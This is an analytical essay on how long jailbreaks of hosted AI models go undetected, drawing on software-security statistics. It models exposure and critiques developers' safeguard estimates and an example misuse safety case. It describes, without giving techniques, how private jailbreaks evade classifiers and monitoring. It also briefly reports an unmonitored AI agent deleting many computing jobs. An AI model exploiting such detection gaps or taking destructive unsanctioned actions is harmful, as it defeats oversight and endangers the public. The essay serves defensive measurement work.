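Companies often notice an intrusion because it disrupts their work or because the attacker demands money. A successful jailbreak doesn't usually disrupt anything, because the user gets the answer and leaves. Anyone harmed later may never learn that a model was involved. Jailbreaks that people use quietly therefore probably take longer to detect than intrusions.

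The averages are less precise if the cases aren't independent, and in software they often aren't. Finding one attack can expose several flaws, as with the Stuxnet worm, which used four zero-days. Ablon and Bogart also heard that many researchers tend to examine a piece of code once someone finds a flaw in it. Jailbreaks may be even more closely connected, since one fix can block many of them. If Bilge and Dumitras's 18 cases were equivalent to only nine independent ones, the 95% interval for their mean would widen to about 170 to 550 days.

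Malware can leave traces that last for years, and an antivirus company can recognise a file long after it first appeared. The main trace of a jailbreak is the conversation, which the developer may delete after a month or never store. But while it exists, a conversation is better evidence than a downloaded file because it shows whether the attack succeeded.

Users often install software fixes slowly or not at all. Ablon and Bogart cite research that found nearly a million machines still infected with the Conficker worm six years after its discovery and the release of a patch. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it for everyone at once, so a jailbreak needn't remain usable long after it is discovered. The software comparison fits downloadable models better, because users can keep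 running the old version.

Developers also have the advantage that every use of a hosted model passes through computers that they or their cloud partners control, whereas the maker of a word processor usually can't see an attacker's document when a victim opens it. But the detection lag still depends on how often a jailbreak is used. If a monitor has an independent 2% chance of catching each use, the average lag would be about five days for a jailbreak used ten times a day, which is as short as Mandiant's dwell times. For one used once a month, it would be about four years, which is almost as long as RAND's exploit lifetimes.

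More people can also find jailbreaks than zero-day vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart report estimates of between 300 and 3,000 top-level vulnerability researchers worldwide, while Reddit's main jailbreaking forum had over 229,000 users. Most of those users were probably not experts, but simple jailbreaks can be found without expertise. This should shorten the lag for the kinds of jailbreak that hobbyists look for, but much less for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, which few hobbyists can test properly.

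### A starting estimate for jailbreaks

Two of these comparisons can help an analyst form a prior (an estimate made before looking at the data) for the detection lag. Bilge and Dumitras's durations show that attackers can exploit a secret weakness for most of a year, and sometimes more than two years, when its maker can't see the attacks. Mandiant's dwell times suggest how quickly defenders can notice an attack on systems they monitor.

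RAND's exploit lifetimes are less useful, though they show that people can keep a technique secret for years. The ages of flaws and the 34-day window shouldn't affect the prior, because neither measures how long anyone exploited something undetected.

Mandiant's median for network intrusions is 14 days, and the dates in Bilge and Dumitras's paper give a median of 277 days for zero-day exploits, about 20 times as long. A hosted model has features of both, so a median somewhere in between seems reasonable. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 60 days.

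The prior for the detection lag should be very wide, because nobody knows whether lags for jailbreaks are closer to those for zero-day exploits or network intrusions. One option is a log-normal distribution with a median of 60 days and a 90% range from two days to about five years. It puts about a quarter of lags below 14 days and a fifth above 312 days. These numbers are a judgement, and another analyst could defend a median of 20 or 150 days.

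The mean of this distribution is about 510 days, which is of little use for a model that has been out for three months. The analyst should cut the distribution off at the model's age. For a 90-day-old model, the median is then about 19 days.

The analyst should also adjust the prior to fit what is known about the jailbreak. If hundreds of people were sharing it on a forum, a median of a week or two would be more sensible. If one careful person was using it on a service with zero data retention, the longer zero-day durations are a better guide, capped at the age of the model. Once the developer has ten or so well-dated jailbreaks of a similar kind, it should give them more weight than any figure from software security, as long as its records go back far enough to include jailbreaks that took a long time to detect.

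## From the lag to the share of days a model is exposed

An analyst can combine all the records of a jailbreak into one estimate of its lag. A developer can then use the typical lag and the rate at which new jailbreaks appear to estimate how much of the time its model has at least one working jailbreak.

### Combining the records of one jailbreak

In the invented case, the developer released the model on day 0 and detected the jailbreak on day 25. The earliest confirmed log hit is from day 12. There is also a forum post with a genuine screenshot from day 9, and a finder reports that the jailbreak first worked for them on day 7.

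The analyst can combine these records with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior weight for each possible start date and multiply it by the likelihood of each record if people started using the jailbreak on that date. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

Suppose the family is every edited version of the template, on this model only, and the prior weights each day since the release equally. If people use the jailbreak about once every two days and the search has a recall of 0.4, it has an 18% chance of a hit on each day in the period of use.

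| Record | Effect on the weight of each start date |
|---|---|
| Release on day 0 | Zero before day 0 |
| Earliest log hit on day 12 | Multiplied by 0.82 for each day of use without a hit |
| Screenshot posted on day 9 | Zero after day 9 |
| Finder's success on day 7 | Zero after day 7 |

Only days 0 to 7 remain as possible start days. The search would have missed five days of use if use started on day 7 and twelve if it started on day 0, so day 7 has a probability of 23% and day 0 only 6%. The median start is day 5. The analyst can report a lag of 20 days, with a 94% probability that it was between 18 and 24, counting edited versions of the template on this model.

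The forum post makes no difference as long as the analyst trusts the finder. If the finder may have misremembered the date, the analyst could keep a fifth of the weight on days 8 and 9. That leaves an 11% chance that the lag was only 16 or 17 days, though the median is still 20. If the finder also wrote the post, the analyst shouldn't treat the two dates as independent.

The prior matters little here because the model is so new. If attackers rush to test new models, exploitation might be 28% less likely to start on each day after release than on the day before. That assumption raises the median lag from 20 days to 23.

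For an older model, the prior can matter more than the records. Suppose the same model had come out 200 days earlier and the developer had 30 days of logs. A prior that gives every day equal weight puts the chance that people were using the jailbreak before the logs began at 78%. No single early date is likely, but there are 195 of them, and the logs can't provide evidence against any of them. The broad prior based on software attacks, with a median lag of 60 days, reduces the chance to 45%. The analyst should publish the results under both priors.

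### The share of days with a working jailbreak

Suppose new jailbreaks come into use at random, at an average rate of ν a day, and each works for an average of m days before the developer fixes it. The number working at any moment then averages ν × m. Because they arrive at random, that number follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of zero is e^(−νm). So:

share of time with at least one working jailbreak = 1 − e^(−νm)

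The formula needs only the mean exposure, whatever the shape of the distribution. The median can't replace the mean, because a few very long exposures can add many exposed days without changing the median.

With one new jailbreak every 60 days and three days to deploy a fix, the result depends heavily on the lag:

| Mean lag | Mean exposure | Share of days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days (counting only from detection) | 3 days | 4.9% |
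| 9.3 days | 12.3 days | 18.5% |
| 22.1 days | 25.1 days | 34% |

The mean lag for the ten invented jailbreaks is 22.1 days, or 9.3 days without the three that were already in use when the logs began. Leaving those three out would undercount exposed days by about 57 a year.

A developer that counts exposure only from detection would report a share of 4.9% when the true share might be 34%. It would also put its effort into fixing jailbreaks faster, when detecting them sooner would help more. With a mean lag of 22.1 days, fixing every jailbreak instantly would reduce the share only from 34% to 31%, while halving the lag would reduce it to 21%.

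The flaw that contractors exploited on Anthropic's platforms is a real example of the two clocks, though it was not a jailbreak. The Next Web reports that one of the models, Mythos Preview, was reachable through the flaw for roughly two weeks. Anthropic's 90-minute response was less than half a percent of that time.

The formula can be wrong if jailbreaks don't arrive independently. If they came in pairs that worked over exactly the same days, with one pair every 120 days, the share of days exposed would fall from 34% to about 19%. The formula also assumes the model has been out for a while. If no jailbreak worked at launch, the chance that at least one works would be about 14% on day 10 and 27% on day 30. But some jailbreaks carry over from older models, as 0DIN found with Fable 5, so a new model may be exposed from launch.

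### Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It gave reasons but no calculation. It expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find, and thought that few people would look for them because its classifiers blocked only a narrow range of uses. It also expected to notice and fix them quickly, and to make the system more robust with each fix.

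If one such jailbreak appeared every 60 days, the estimate would require a mean exposure of at most 6 to 13 days. Anthropic expects simple fixes to take 1–10 days, which could take up most of that time.

The invented 34% doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate, because the two figures cover different jailbreaks. Anthropic's estimate counted only "publicly known" jailbreaks, meaning those that anyone could readily find by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". If one person used a jailbreak privately for 60 days, then posted it, and Anthropic fixed it two days later, the jailbreak would add two days to Anthropic's measure and 62 to the exposure measured here.

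Anthropic considered private jailbreaks separately. It doubted that a lone attacker would find one before the bounty hunters did, and it thought an attacker was unlikely to get lasting help from one bought on the black market. The buyer would need a seller who sold only to people who wouldn't report the jailbreak, even for a bounty, and would risk detection during the purchase. Such sales may well be rare, but when one happens, the buyers' silence would also tend to make the lag long.

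As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had been publicly available at any time in more than six months. This is fairly strong evidence that models were rarely exposed to public jailbreaks. If each jailbreak lasted three days, a model would be exposed one day in ten if a new one appeared about every 28 days, and the chance of seeing none in six months would be about 0.2%. Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed many jailbreaks that an ordinary search would find.

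The evidence on private jailbreaks was less reassuring. Anthropic now called it "plausible" that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak alone, which it had called unlikely nine months earlier. It still thought this less likely than an attack with a public jailbreak, arguing that even extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model's answers considerably worse.

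That argument depends on how good the red-teaming is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) reads Anthropic's August 2026 risk report as indicating that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If one outside team can find jailbreaks that a bounty with 100 active participants misses, a skilled private attacker might too, and wouldn't report them to Anthropic as the institute does.

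### The month in an example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying that the risk is rising towards a set threshold.

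A footnote calls the month an arbitrary stand-in for the time the developer needs "to notice and mitigate risk", which includes the detection lag. But the claim in the safety case counts the month from when the developer identifies the risk. A developer that took 22 days to notice a jailbreak and then a full month to mitigate it would satisfy the claim but exceed the footnote's limit by 22 days.

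To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who start attacks at random times. At some point a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards, and the novices still at work then progress as fast as if the model had no safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

If the repair takes one of those three months, the developer has about 60 days to notice the jailbreak. In the fits to the ten invented jailbreaks, 7% of lags exceed 60 days under the exponential distribution and about 12% under the log-normal. The developer would miss the deadline in those cases even though every repair was on time.

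The safety case partly addresses this by having a red team search for jailbreaks throughout the deployment, including on social media and black markets, so the developer doesn't have to wait to catch an attacker. The safety case also assumes that the red teamers are more competent on average than individual novices. But the public is much larger than the red team, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, and one lucky novice could find a jailbreak that the red team misses. The developer's daily patches wouldn't help, because they cover only jailbreaks that its classifiers identify, people report online or bounty hunters submit.

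The three-month figure may also be too pessimistic for a private jailbreak. In the simulation, every novice benefits at once, whereas a jailbreak one person keeps secret adds much less to the total risk. The figure may be too optimistic for a public jailbreak, since the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. And if a jailbreak could enable large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow even with instant detection. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

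### Days of exposure and amount of harm

The share of exposed days treats every jailbreak alike, however many people use it and whatever they get from it. Two invented jailbreaks show how misleading that can be:

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 90 days | 2 days |
| Accounts that used it | 1 | 400 |
| Successful answers | 60 | 900 |
| Most answers to one account | 60 | 5 |

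For biological weapons, A is probably worse, because only A's user got the dozens of answers that worry Anthropic most. If each answer contained a working software exploit, B could easily be worse despite its short lag.

When use is growing, most of it happens shortly before detection. If use doubles every three days for 20 days, about half of all uses fall in the last three. Detecting the jailbreak three days sooner would shorten the lag by only 15% but prevent about half the uses. For the same reason, if the first use was a week earlier than expected, the extra week may add very few conversations to the total.

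The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a long exposure that apparently did little harm. In its safeguards report, Anthropic had said it would treat a classifier outage that led to harmful answers as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It had expected outages to be rare. The Next Web reports that most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and that Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got hired.

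Anthropic nevertheless thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But thezvi thinks a single conversation could substantially help an attacker who is stuck on only one or two steps. A count of long conversations would miss that attacker. Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from its models in February from "very low" to "low", so it evidently didn't consider the lack of visible misuse conclusive.

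Harm can also shorten a lag. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic, again not a jailbreak, that staff noticed because an unmonitored AI agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs. If visible damage alerts a developer, some of its most harmful cases may have the shortest lags, so a falling average lag wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

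Existing severity scales don't fill this gap. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. CNAS proposed scoring universality, depth (whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent), the danger of what it unlocks, and how widely it can spread. Both scales rate what people could do with a jailbreak, so a jailbreak with one user could get the same score as one with thousands.

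A developer should therefore publish the number of affected conversations beside the lag. Ideally it would also give the number of accounts, the severity of the answers, and the most answers any one account received, with the number of days over which it received them. These figures would let a reader tell A from B, and none of them requires publishing anyone's prompts.

The counts need the same corrections as the lag. If a search with a recall of 0.4 confirms 40 conversations, the true number is probably about 100, plus any in expired logs or from customers with zero retention. A count of zero doesn't rule out exploitation. If there were five such conversations, the same search would miss all of them about 8% of the time, and five might be enough for an attacker who needed only one answer.
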